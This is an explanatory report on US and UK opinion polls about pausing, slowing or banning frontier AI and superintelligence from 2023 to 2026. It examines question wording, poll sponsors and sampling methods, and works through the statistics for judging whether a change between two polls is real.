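# Public support in the US and UK for pausing or slowing frontier AI: what the polls show, 2023 to 2026

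## What have Americans and Britons been asked about slowing AI, and by whom?

Since early 2023, polling firms have asked Americans and Britons whether companies should slow, pause or stop work on the most powerful artificial intelligence. Some questions concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Others concern superintelligence, AI that would outperform humans at essentially all mental tasks, which pollsters often call "superhuman" or "smarter-than-human" AI. Many questions use only the term "AI", so respondents have to decide what it covers.

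The questions come in four kinds that measure different things, though headlines tend to present all the answers as support for slowing AI down.

### Four kinds of question

In a pace question, pollsters ask only whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed. The Sentience Institute, an American research group, asked Americans this in 2023 and found that 49% thought development was too fast, 2.5% too slow and 30% fine as it was. For *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University asked whether AI was developing faster than people had expected, which is a different question because someone can be surprised by the speed and still be pleased with it.

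In July 2023 the polling firm YouGov asked 1,001 American voters whether "we should slow down the development and deployment of artificial intelligence" or speed it up, and 72% chose slowing down. The AI Policy Institute, a new think tank, commissioned the poll and announced the result in *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*. The institute reported that 8% wanted to go faster. However, *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a running list of polls by the research group AI Impacts, gives 12% for that option and lists the 8% under a different item in the same survey.

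A pause is a temporary halt, either for a fixed time or until a condition is met. On 3 April 2023 YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults whether they would support "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development", after telling them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for one. Of these adults, 69% supported the pause and 13% opposed it.

A ban legally prohibits building a specified kind of AI, with no end date. The nearest example comes from an autumn 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that campaigns against the race to build superintelligence. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30% thought that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. Another 34% would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe.

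That second group chose something closer to a conditional pause than a ban, yet the Future of Life Institute (2025) added the two groups together and reported that 64% opposed development until superhuman AI is proven safe. The poll accompanied the institute's public appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which is similarly ambiguous. Its signatories call for a prohibition, "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in. One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". A few months earlier, pollsters for Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) had asked about a similar policy, a "temporary pause" on systems that can outperform humans at most tasks, to last until stronger regulations are in place.

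A person can hold one of these views without holding the next. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still oppose a slowdown, perhaps because they expect China to carry on regardless or would rather see the law catch up. Someone who wants a slowdown may think a six-month halt is too blunt a measure, or too short to achieve anything. And someone who wants superintelligence banned may not want to slow other AI at all. FLI took this position when it launched its statement. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) wrote that the signatories wanted controllable tools for health, energy and education "rather than slowing down AI development".

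### The events behind the questions

Pollsters mostly took their proposals from the news. Five moments supplied most of the material.

- **November 2022.** OpenAI released ChatGPT. The older polls on the AI Impacts list deal with jobs, safety, regulation and support for AI research; no pause appears among the entries before 2023.
- **March 2023.** Elon Musk and more than 1,100 others signed an open letter, organised by FLI, that asked AI labs to stop developing certain large systems for at least six months. They wrote of an "out-of-control race", in a passage that appears in ITIF's *Elon Musk and Over 1,100 Others Say AI Race Is 'Dangerous'* (2023). (ITIF, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, is a think tank in Washington.)
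- **October 2025.** FLI released its superintelligence statement and its poll together. Fortune (2025) counted the strategist Steve Bannon and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, among more than 1,000 signatories.
- **July 2026.** Employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". As Fortune (2026) reported, they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* put the number of signatures above 1,200 and pointed out that the staff had not called for a stop or a pause.
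- **September 2026.** Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for an immediate slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed within hours, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. By the next day Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, could report that the four biggest labs had all endorsed a slower pace.

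YouGov asked its pause question within a week of the news about the 2023 letter. The slowdown question came slightly earlier. On 19 March 2023, Public First, a British research firm, asked Americans whether to accelerate AI development, slow it or keep the pace about the same.

Because poll questions followed the news, pollsters had less reason to keep asking about a six-month pause once it stopped being a live proposal, not long after the spring of 2023. The meaning of "slowing down" may also have shifted. In 2023, critics demanded it of the companies. Anyone who answers a slowdown question after September 2026 may know that the companies' own chief executives have asked for it too, at least in words.

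### Who answers

Researchers build a probability panel by selecting people at random, usually by address, and inviting them to take surveys, so nobody can volunteer to join. The Pew Research Center and NORC at the University of Chicago, which polls with the Associated Press as AP-NORC, both run such panels in the United States. In Britain, the social research organisation NatCen used its probability panel in November 2024 to survey adults about AI for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

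Opt-in panels, by contrast, are made up of people who volunteer. People who sign up with YouGov, for instance, earn points for answering surveys. Cint, another supplier, sells access to many such panels at once. The pollster then weights the answers, counting some people more and others less, until the sample resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and education. This method is cheap and quick, which is how YouGov could question more than 20,000 people in a day. But weighting can correct only for traits that the pollster measures. If people who enjoy online surveys are also more at ease with technology than others of the same age and education, weighting won't correct for that difference, which could skew a poll about AI.

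*What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a 2025 review by Dreksler, Law and colleagues for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found that only 18% of the surveys they could classify used probability samples. Another 39% adjusted an online sample in some way, and 43% recruited online without quotas or adjustments. These figures mainly describe academic work, since 92% of the surveys came from academic publications. Commercial pollsters nearly always weight their samples.

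Some polls fit neither category. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), conducted for FLI, reached people through text messages and a panel, and described all of them as randomly selected. A random sample is only as representative as the list it is drawn from, so one drawn from a panel of volunteers still contains only volunteers.

Pollsters also survey different populations. YouGov's own AI surveys usually cover adults or adult citizens. The AI Policy Institute polls voters, and its June 2026 report covered only likely voters, who tend to be older and more educated than adults in general (AI Policy Institute, 2026). Two such polls can therefore produce different results even if their methods are the same.

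### Who pays

Many of the polls are independent of campaign groups. News organisations such as Fox News, Reuters and The Economist commission some, and universities run others, including Quinnipiac, Monmouth and the University of Pennsylvania, home of the Annenberg Public Policy Center. YouGov also conducts its own polls on AI.

Other sponsors have taken a position on AI policy. FLI, the AI Policy Institute and ControlAI, a campaign group that has commissioned polling in Britain, favour restrictions. When the AI Policy Institute launched, it said that the field lacked an organisation "to both gauge and shape public opinion" and that it intended to fill that role.

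The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, is on the other side of the debate. When the 2023 letter appeared, its director argued in *The Sky Is Not Falling* (Castro) against any pause, saying it would let China gain an advantage. A press report that ITIF reproduced described the center as an industry group backed by Cisco, eBay and Google. In 2024 the center partnered with Public First on a survey of more than 2,000 British adults, and *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

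A poll's sponsor picks the topic and has a say in the wording, which can change the answers a good deal. In the 2024 British survey, for example, respondents had to choose between keeping the UK at the technological frontier and developing AI responsibly, even if that meant a slower pace and a possible Chinese lead. This is a fair question about a trade-off, but it is a harder test of support for slowing down than a question without a competing goal.

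Sponsors also decide what to publish. AI Impacts warns that two American groups on its list, Data for Progress and Rethink Priorities, may decide whether to release a survey based on its results. Sponsors can also be selective within a single press release. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but that figure includes everyone who gave any answer other than support for the status quo of fast, unregulated development, which 5% backed. The Center for Data Innovation's side was selective too. ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI, But Worried About Jobs* (2024) highlights the unpopularity of banning AI research but omits the question on whether to accelerate, maintain or slow development, which Dupont and colleagues discuss in the full report.

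A sponsor cannot choose the answers to its poll. Once the wording is fixed, a firm like YouGov puts the questions to the same panel it uses for everyone else. The AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll is therefore about as good a sample of American voters as YouGov's other work, and anyone who distrusts the institute should look hardest at its questions. Sponsors can make this scrutiny easier, as the institute did for its June 2026 survey by publishing the complete results and testing whether voters' preferences held when the wording changed.

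### Why the same question twice beats two questions once

A poll result depends not only on public opinion but also on the question's wording, the pollster's way of sampling and weighting (its house effect), and chance in who is sampled, which the margin of error describes. All of these can differ between polls from two firms that asked different questions, so a ten-point rise from one to the other might reflect a change in opinion or more favorable wording.

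A tracked question is one that a single pollster repeats in the same words to similar samples at different dates. Because the wording and the house effect stay roughly the same, their influence largely cancels out when one result is subtracted from the other, leaving real change plus chance. This holds even for a slanted question. A campaign group's loaded question is poor evidence of how many people want a pause, but if the group asks it twice and publishes both results, it can be decent evidence of whether the number is growing.

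Repeated questions about slowing AI are scarce. Dreksler and colleagues found "remarkably few" trackers of opinion on AI and, as of January 2025, knew of none in the United States, although some individual questions had been repeated there. In Britain, one government department tracked attitudes to AI from 2019 to 2022, another ran three waves between 2021 and 2023, and the Office for National Statistics now asks about AI every fortnight. For the first and last of these, the review lists topics such as awareness, use, and benefits against risks, but nothing on speed. More repeated surveys have appeared since. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for instance, covers two waves on a probability panel, in February–March and June–July 2026, that shared a core set of questions.

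Public collections of poll questions are a starting point for finding questions that have been asked more than once. AI Impacts lists 45 American surveys up to January 2024, with wordings and notes on sponsors. The list needs checking against the original polls, because a summary of the same material, AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), seems to report YouGov's figure for total support for a pause in August 2023 as strong support. GovAI's review draws on a larger database, AI SHARE, which holds about 1,800 questions from 218 studies between 2014 and 2023. Its builders, writing for Brookings, say they update it continuously. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling* sorts 1,785 questions into 37 groups by meaning. Its group on concern about extinction has three questions from two organisations, so a trend drawn from them would reflect differences in wording and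 method as well as any change in opinion.

The longest series of pause questions in the AI Impacts list spans less than five months. It is YouGov's, which asked about a six-month pause in April, June and August 2023. The first wording is a weakness in the series, because the 3 April version opened by citing technology leaders and "profound risks to society and humanity". Other questions span longer periods. YouGov asked in August 2023 whether AI should be more or less regulated, and YouGov (2026) offered the same five options, from "much more" to "much less", in a survey that ended on 2 April 2026.

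The same poll question can also refer to different technology at different times. When YouGov first asked about pausing "some kinds of AI development", the frontier was GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a few weeks earlier. By the summer of 2026, the frontier included Anthropic's Mythos 5, which the company had to suspend for several weeks to comply with export controls. A person could answer the question differently in 2023 and 2026 without having changed their view of GPT-4.

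## How big must a change between two polls be to count as real?

When a pollster asks the same question twice, the results rarely match exactly, even if nobody has changed their mind. Each poll reaches different people, and chance will put a few more supporters in one sample than in the other. Statisticians can calculate how large a gap chance is likely to produce, using the sample sizes, the percentages and an allowance for weighting.

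### From one percentage to a change between two

Suppose that exactly half of American adults support a pause, and a pollster questions 1,000 of them, picked purely at random. The sample might contain 500 supporters, or 485, or 520. The standard error (SE) is the typical distance between the poll's percentage and the true one:

SE = √( p × (1 − p) / n )

Here p is the share of people who give a particular answer and n is the number of respondents. With p = 0.5 and n = 1,000, the standard error is 0.0158, or about 1.6 percentage points. A pollster has to question four times as many people to halve it. The standard error is largest when opinion splits evenly, but at 70% support with 1,000 respondents it is still 1.4 points.

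About 95% of random samples land within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. That gives the margin of error:

margin = 1.96 × SE

For 1,000 people at 50%, the margin is 3.1 points. It applies to a single result, though, and a change involves two results, each with its own luck. One poll may come out too low and the next too high. If the samples are separate, the squares of their standard errors add up:

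SE of a change = √( SE₁² + SE₂² )

For two random samples of 1,000, the standard error of the difference in support is √(1.58² + 1.58²), or 2.24 points. Multiplying that by 1.96 shows that support near 50% has to move by about 4.4 points to pass the usual 95% test. Anyone who used the 3.1-point margin of a single poll as the threshold would report a change about one time in six when there was none. When both polls have the same margin, multiplying it by 1.4 gives the correct threshold.

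If opinion hadn't changed, luck alone would produce a gap large enough to pass the test less than 5% of the time. Opinion may still have changed when the gap is too small to pass, because two polls of this size would usually miss a real 3-point rise in support.

Two common ways of presenting polls need a wider margin. One is net support, the share in favour (a) minus the share against (b):

SE of net support = √( (a + b − (a − b)²) / n )

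In a two-candidate race, the standard error of the lead is about twice that of either candidate's share, because a sample with too many supporters of one candidate usually has too few of the other. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* gives an example in which a candidate's lead grows from 5 points to 8 between two polls, each with a 3-point margin of error. The margin of error on that 3-point change is 8 points. Pause questions have more undecided respondents, so the extra error from measuring a lead instead of a single share is somewhat smaller, but still large.

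A change within a subgroup also has to be larger to count as real. A poll of 1,067 people contains about 160 Hispanic adults if they appear in proportion to their numbers, and Pew Research Center puts the margin of error for such a group at 8 points. A change between two polls in a group of that size has to reach 11 points.

### What weighting costs

No pollster in this field has a purely random sample, so they all weight their answers, and weighting costs precision. If one young man's answers count three times over, the result depends heavily on which young man happened to respond. The design effect (deff) measures the loss:

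margin = 1.96 × √( deff × p × (1 − p) / n )

When a poll loses precision only because of unequal weights, the design effect is 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. YouGov used this formula for the Hoover Institution's *Hoover Institute Poll* (2022), which surveyed 1,517 adults. The weights had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so the design effect was 1.16 and the margin of error was 2.7 points, compared with 2.5 for a simple random sample.

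Most pollsters don't publish a design effect, but a reader can recover one from the margin:

deff = ( published margin / margin for a simple random sample )²

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), for instance, reports a margin of error of 4.2 points for 1,007 respondents. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 3.09 points. Dividing 4.2 by 3.09 and squaring the result gives a design effect of 1.85, so the 1,007 respondents provide about as much information as 544 people picked at random. The Annenberg Public Policy Center publishes both the design effect and the margin of error for its summer 2026 survey of 1,320 adults, which makes it possible to check this method. The design effect of 1.67 implies a margin of 3.49 points, and the center reports 3.48.

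Other polls differ in their samples. CBS News (2026) and The Economist/YouGov (2026) both used YouGov's panel, as did YouGov's *Emerging Technology* (2023), conducted in late April. *AI Principles* (2026) is a February poll of likely voters recruited through web panels.

| Poll | Respondents | Published margin | Design effect | Change needed between two such polls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | 1,000 | ±3.4 | 1.2 | 4.8 points |
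| CBS News, May 2026 | 2,064 | ±2.7 | 1.6 | 3.8 points |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 1,320 | ±3.48 | 1.67 | 4.9 points |
| The Economist/YouGov, February 2026 | 1,551 | ±3.3 | 1.8 | 4.7 points |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 | ±4.2 | 1.85 | 5.9 points |
| *AI Principles*, February 2026 | 1,004 | ±4.7 | 2.3 | 6.6 points |

For two polls of about 1,000 people each, typical weighting raises the smallest change that counts as real from 4.4 points to 5 or 6. The two polls at the bottom of the table also gave less weight to people who failed attention checks, which probably explains part of their larger design effects.

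A published margin of error that exactly matches the formula for a simple random sample is suspect. In *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues examined 96 polls from the 2012 Senate races. Only 19 reported a margin larger than that formula gives, and 14 of those came from YouGov. Most of the other pollsters had weighted their results but calculated the margin as if they hadn't.

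All of this assumes that the two polls question different people. If a pollster goes back to the same people, much of the sampling error cancels out, because someone with unusual views in March will probably still have them in July. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed the same 1,241 people in both of its 2026 waves, and opposition to new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61%. The 95% range for that rise is 7 to 17 points if the waves are treated as separate samples, but 9 to 16 points if each person's answers are compared across waves.

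### YouGov's two polls of April 2023

On 3 April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 adults about a six-month pause and found 69% in support and 13% opposed. Between 7 and 11 April, it surveyed 1,000 adult citizens and asked about a third of them the identical question, including the opening about technology leaders and "profound risks". In that group, 61% supported a pause and 19% opposed it.

The standard error of the 3 April result is √(0.69 × 0.31 / 20,810), or 0.32 points. For the later result, with about 333 respondents, it is √(0.61 × 0.39 / 333), or 2.67 points. The standard error of the change is therefore 2.69 points, nearly all of it from the smaller group. YouGov gave the later poll's margin of error only as "approximately 3%", which is not precise enough to calculate a design effect, but its survey two weeks later had a design effect of 1.2. Applying that figure to both polls raises the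 standard error of the change to 2.95 points.

The 8-point drop is 2.7 times the standard error, above the cutoff of 1.96. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. The 95% range for the drop is about 2 to 14 points. The design effect would have to be nearly twice the 1.2 used here before chance became a plausible explanation.

Support for a pause may therefore have fallen within about a week. But the two polls also differed in several other ways:

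- On 3 April the pause question came straight after one about whether AI would overtake human intelligence. In the later poll it came after questions about how humanity might end, in which respondents considered AI alongside eight other threats, such as nuclear weapons and asteroids.
- The 3 April poll covered adults, and the later one only adult citizens.
- The earlier survey had three questions and took a single day. The later one was longer and ran for five days, and YouGov matched panel members to a random sample drawn from a large census survey.
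- The open letter was fresh news on 3 April. By the later poll, its critics had had several more days to reply.

Both polls also asked how concerned people were that AI might end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned each time. If the later sample had contained people less worried about AI, that figure should have fallen too. The change of population is therefore a weak explanation, and question order, format and the fading news are better ones. The question order could have raised or lowered support for a pause. Thinking about extinction might make a pause more attractive, but AI ranked only fifth of the nine threats for concern, well behind nuclear weapons, and the comparison might have made AI seem less urgent.

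We can't tell from the polls whether these explanations account for the drop or people really changed their minds. The drop is too big to be chance, but it isn't good evidence that Americans had become less supportive of a pause.

### YouGov's test of three wordings

YouGov designed the later poll to test the effect of wording, after critics complained that the original question mentioned only the people who wanted a pause. It randomly assigned respondents to one of three versions. Support was 57% with a bare question about "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development", 61% with the original wording, and 60% with a version that added the critics' case. YouGov concluded that wording seemed "to have little effect here".

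Random assignment makes this comparison much cleaner than the one between the two polls. All three groups answered the same survey over the same days, so only wording and chance can explain a difference between them. But the groups are small. With 333 people in each and support near 60%, the standard error of a difference is √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 333), or 3.8 points. Two versions have to differ by 7.4 points to pass the test, or by about 8 once weighting is included.

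YouGov would therefore have missed even a true effect of 7 points about half the time. The effect would have had to be nearly 11 points for YouGov to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The 4-point gap between the bare question and the original wording is compatible with the mention of technology leaders having no effect, or with it adding 11 points.

"Little effect" is therefore too strong. The experiment does make a very large effect, say 15 points, unlikely, and the 57% for the bare question suggests that loaded wording did not produce all of the 69%. YouGov could easily have run a bigger test. If it had split its 20,810 respondents of 3 April into three groups, it could have detected a gap of less than 2 points.

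### The errors that the margin leaves out

So far the only source of error has been luck in who gets picked. A poll can also be biased, which means that it would miss in the same direction however often the pollster repeated it. Statisticians combine the two:

total error = √( SE² + bias² )

A poll of 1,000 people with a standard error of 1.6 points and a bias of 3 points has a total error of 3.4 points. Polling 10,000 people would reduce the standard error to 0.5, but the total error would only fall to 3. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (2024) recommends that pollsters publish a margin based on the total error. In practice they base it only on the standard error, which they can calculate, because they usually have no way of knowing the bias.

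*Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling* (2022) describes how house effects, the systematic differences between pollsters, appear when many firms poll the same race. Analysts can then compare the results to see which firms tend to report higher figures. This is rarely possible for pause questions, because few firms have used the same wording at the same time. Rethink Priorities set out to replicate YouGov's April poll that same month, but a gap between the two sets of figures would reflect both a house effect and chance, with no obvious way to separate them.

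*Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (Pew Research Center, 2023) checked three probability panels and three opt-in samples against official statistics on 28 subjects, such as health, work and benefits. The probability panels were off by 2.6 points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. All the opt-in samples came close on the 2020 presidential vote, but on average they overstated the share of adults receiving food stamps by 16 points. No official statistics exist for opinions about AI, so nobody can check a pause question this way.

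**Careless and dishonest answers.** Some people join opt-in panels for the rewards and click through without reading. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) describes a survey of 11,114 opt-in respondents that included four trap questions. Asked whether they had ever visited the International Space Station, 10% said yes. In all, 18% failed at least one trap question.

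These respondents tend to say yes and to pick options near the top of the list rather than answer evenly at random. In Mercer's survey, 7% answered yes to at least 10 of 15 yes-or-no questions. If 7% of a sample supports whatever the pollster proposes, and real support among everyone else is 60%, the poll would show 63%. Removing everyone who fell into a trap cut Mercer's 7% to 1%. But if a pollster adds such a screen between two waves, measured support could drop by 2 or 3 points with no change in opinion.

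The problem is worse in some subgroups, partly because insincere respondents often claim to be young or Hispanic. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) describes an Economist/YouGov poll that appeared to show that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth, a result that was almost certainly wrong.

**Non-response.** Probability panels avoid most of the problems of opt-in panels, but non-response can still skew their results. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) reports that 86% of the panel members invited to a June 2026 survey took part, but that the response rate was 3% when counting everyone who had declined to join the panel or had since left it. If people who distrust technology are less willing to join, the panel could be skewed in the same way as an opt-in panel.

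Enns and Marshall (2026) argue in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* that random recruitment is no longer a reliable sign of accuracy. They work for Verasight, which conducts surveys of both kinds. The 3% figure somewhat supports their argument. But Pew's comparison with official statistics is more direct evidence, though Pew has its own probability panel to defend. In that comparison, the probability panels had less than half the error.

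### How large the hidden errors are

Elections are the best place to find out, because the votes eventually show who was right. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues compared 4,221 polls with the results of 608 American state-level elections between 1998 and 2014. All the polls came from the last three weeks of the campaign, when few voters were still changing their minds. The typical error was 3.5 points, about twice what the published margins implied. (They measured it as a root mean square, which gives large misses extra weight.)

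A poll of 800 people has a margin of error of 3.5 points, so its typical error should be about half that, but the typical error was as large as the margin itself. The polls' 95% confidence intervals contained the true result for only 73% of Senate polls and 88% of presidential polls. Part of the extra error was bias shared by polls of the same race, which averaged about 2 points in Senate and governor races and isn't removed by averaging more polls.

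Doubling the margin of error is a rule of thumb. Raphael Nishimura, commenting on *Survey Statistics* (2026), a blog post about the study, objected that bias doesn't shrink as samples grow, so no fixed multiple of the margin can be right. One of the study's authors agreed, calling the factor of two a convenient summary. A follow-up post, also titled *Survey Statistics* (2026), uses work by the statistician Xiao-Li Meng to show that the true error of a huge opt-in sample can be many times the stated error.

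YouGov's poll of 3 April 2023 is the kind of poll Nishimura had in mind. Its margin of error from chance alone is 0.6 points. But if true support were 60% and supporters were 10% more likely than other people to be in the sample, the poll would show 62.3%, an error nearly four times the margin.

Pollsters also have to guess who will vote in an election, which they don't have to do in a survey of all adults about AI. But most people know what voting for a candidate means, whereas "some kinds of AI development" can be interpreted in many ways. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suspect that wording and interpretation cause fewer problems in election polls than in other polls. I would not assume that pause questions are any more accurate than election polls.

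Comparing two polls that ask the same question cancels a bias only if the bias stays constant, as Shirani-Mehr and colleagues note, and it may not stay constant over three years. Pew Research Center calculated in May 2026 that someone running five AI bots on opt-in surveys could in theory earn $30,000 a month, compared with $22 from cheating on Pew's own panel. If bots have become more common since 2023, the results of an opt-in series could drift even though its wording and weighting never changed.

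### A rule of thumb

When two polls by the same pollster use the same wording, population and a similar questionnaire, a change must exceed 1.4 times the published margin of error to count as real. With about 1,000 respondents, a change of 5 or 6 points is probably real. A third poll is worth waiting for, especially when a pollster has repeated many questions, since about one in 20 will show a change that large by chance even if opinion hasn't moved. Several small changes in the same direction can also reveal a trend, even if none is large enough alone. If the pollster has moved the question or changed the format, YouGov's 8-point drop suggests that the usual threshold is too low.

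When two pollsters use the same wording, about 10 points is a sensible minimum for counting a change as real. If each poll has a typical error of 3.5 points, as in the election study, the difference between them has a typical error of 4.95 points. Multiplying that by 1.96, for 95% confidence, gives 9.7 points. If the wording also differs, no gap is large enough to show that opinion changed.

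## Did opinion change when ChatGPT appeared?

Americans became more worried about AI in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. It is harder to tell whether they also became more supportive of restricting it, because few pollsters had asked about that before. Four groups of researchers ran surveys both before and after the release. The Pew Research Center asks how people feel about AI, GovAI asked whether AI needs careful management, the sociologist Jason Jones asks whether people support developing it, and the Sentience Institute asks about bans.

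Only the institute's questions are close to the subject of slowing or banning AI, and the bans it asked about repeatedly were on sentient machines and human-machine combinations, not frontier AI. None of these series has a question from before ChatGPT about a slowdown or pause.

### Pew: concern jumped in 2023

Every year since 2021, Pew has asked Americans how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel. Pew Research Center publishes the whole series:

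| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all the change came between the 2022 and 2023 readings, when the "more concerned" share rose by 14 points. Pew Research Center's (2026) latest survey, of 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June, had a margin of error of 1.8 points. Two surveys of that precision must differ by about 2.5 points for the difference to be statistically significant, so the rise is more than five times what chance could plausibly produce. A change of method doesn't explain it either, because Pew ran its panel entirely online from October 2016 to June 2024, which covers both readings.

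Since 2023 the overall figure has stayed within a 2-point range, which is no detectable change. But by 2025 Democrats had grown more concerned and Republicans less so, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*.

Pew took the 2022 reading in mid-December, about two weeks after ChatGPT came out, so it isn't strictly a "before" figure. But it barely differs from the 2021 reading, which suggests that the release had no immediate effect on concern, and that the shift came at some point in the following seven or eight months. The "equally" share fell by 10 points and the "more excited" share by 5, so most of the shift probably came from people who had been equally concerned and excited, though Pew's totals can't show how individuals changed their answers.

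All this is indirect evidence about support for slowing AI. Pew asks how people feel about the use of AI in daily life, rather than about the development of new systems. Someone who worries about losing a job to AI, or about faked videos, may want stricter rules on its use but have no view on how fast companies should build the next model.

### The Sentience Institute: three bans, asked repeatedly

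*Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) questioned 1,232 American adults in November and December 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. In April and May 2023, 1,169 new people answered almost exactly the same questionnaire, and that summer another 1,099 answered a supplement with different questions.

The polling firm Ipsos recruited these samples from online panels, using quotas for age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income, and the researchers weighted the answers to match the census. The institute calls the samples nationally representative, but they are good opt-in samples rather than random ones.

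Respondents read a series of statements and said how far they agreed with each. Three of the statements backed a "global ban" on developing AI-enhanced humans, robot-human hybrids, and sentience in robots or AIs, respectively. The questionnaire defined sentience as the capacity for positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering. In 2021, 63.4% supported the ban on AI-enhanced humans, 64.6% the ban on hybrids and 57.7% the ban on sentience.

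These percentages exclude people who chose "no opinion". Pauketat and colleagues report that an average of about 15% did so on these three questions. If that share applies to the sentience ban, about 49% of everyone asked supported it.

Support for the sentience ban rose 4.3 points between 2021 and spring 2023, to 62%, but the rise narrowly misses statistical significance. After weighting, the 2021 sample is equivalent to 942 people and the 2023 sample to 1,109. Excluding the 15% without an opinion leaves about 800 and 940. With samples of that size, the two results have to differ by about 4.6 points to be statistically significant.

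Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, called opinion "largely consistent" with 2021. They compared 93 results from the two waves, using a stricter standard than the usual 95% test to allow for chance differences. Nine changes met that standard, including a rise in how threatening people found AI. Support for the bans also rose, but they listed this among the raw changes that would need more data to confirm.

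A later summary by the Sentience Institute makes a stronger claim, listing support for banning "sentience-related AI technologies" among the significant increases. It uses measures that combine several questions, and an average of three answers is less noisy than any one of them. An analysis with fewer comparisons can also use a less strict significance threshold, so the two accounts are probably compatible. Support for the sentience ban, measured on its own, probably rose by 2023, but this is unproven.

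*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that 66% of the 1,099 adults in the institute's next wave, in November and December 2024, supported the sentience ban. That is 4 points above 2023, which again isn't quite enough on its own to show a rise. But it is 8.3 points above 2021, well over the threshold of about 4.7 for that comparison, and the 95% range for the rise since 2021 is roughly 4 to 13 points. Support for this ban therefore almost certainly grew between late 2021 and late 2024, though we can't tell from these surveys how much of the growth came in the first months after ChatGPT. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reports that the institute ran a further wave in 2025.

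During the 2024 wave, the researchers put the same questions to 1,510 people on Prolific, a platform where volunteers take paid studies. Only 57% of them supported the sentience ban. If the institute had switched to Prolific after 2021, it would have compared 58% in 2021 with 57% in 2024 and concluded that support had barely changed. Prolific users had much more experience of AI (64% had held a conversation with one, against 29% of the main sample) and saw less risk in it. Differences in age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI did not reliably account for the gap in attitudes, so a pollster couldn't remove it simply by weighting the sample.

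Support for a ban on sentient AI probably reflects some of the same unease that a question about dangerous AI would measure. In the 2021 data, respondents who found AI threatening were more likely to favour caution about sentient AI, while moral concern for such AIs had no correlation with favouring caution. This suggests that people don't support a ban in order to avoid creating something that suffers. Support for a ban on sentient AI is still a poor proxy for support for a ban on superintelligence, which could in principle outperform humans at everything without feeling anything.

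### What the institute asked only after ChatGPT

*Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023), the 2023 supplement, contains the questions closest to current debates. In this survey, 49% thought AI was developing too fast, about 71% backed regulation that slows development, and 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. The institute also repeated YouGov's question about a six-month pause. There are no comparable answers from before November 2022, so these results can't show whether ChatGPT had changed opinion by mid-2023.

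The institute's summary reports 69% support for a ban on developing sentient AI in 2023, but the main survey that spring found 62%. The higher figure must come from the supplement, which is easy to mistake for part of the series. Comparing it with the 58% from 2021 would suggest a rise of 11 points, when the repeated question shows a rise of 4. The two 2023 results are only weeks or months apart, and the gap between them is too big for chance. The supplement dealt with the risks, safety and regulation of AI, so its other questions may have raised support for a ban, much as question order may have affected YouGov's two polls that April.

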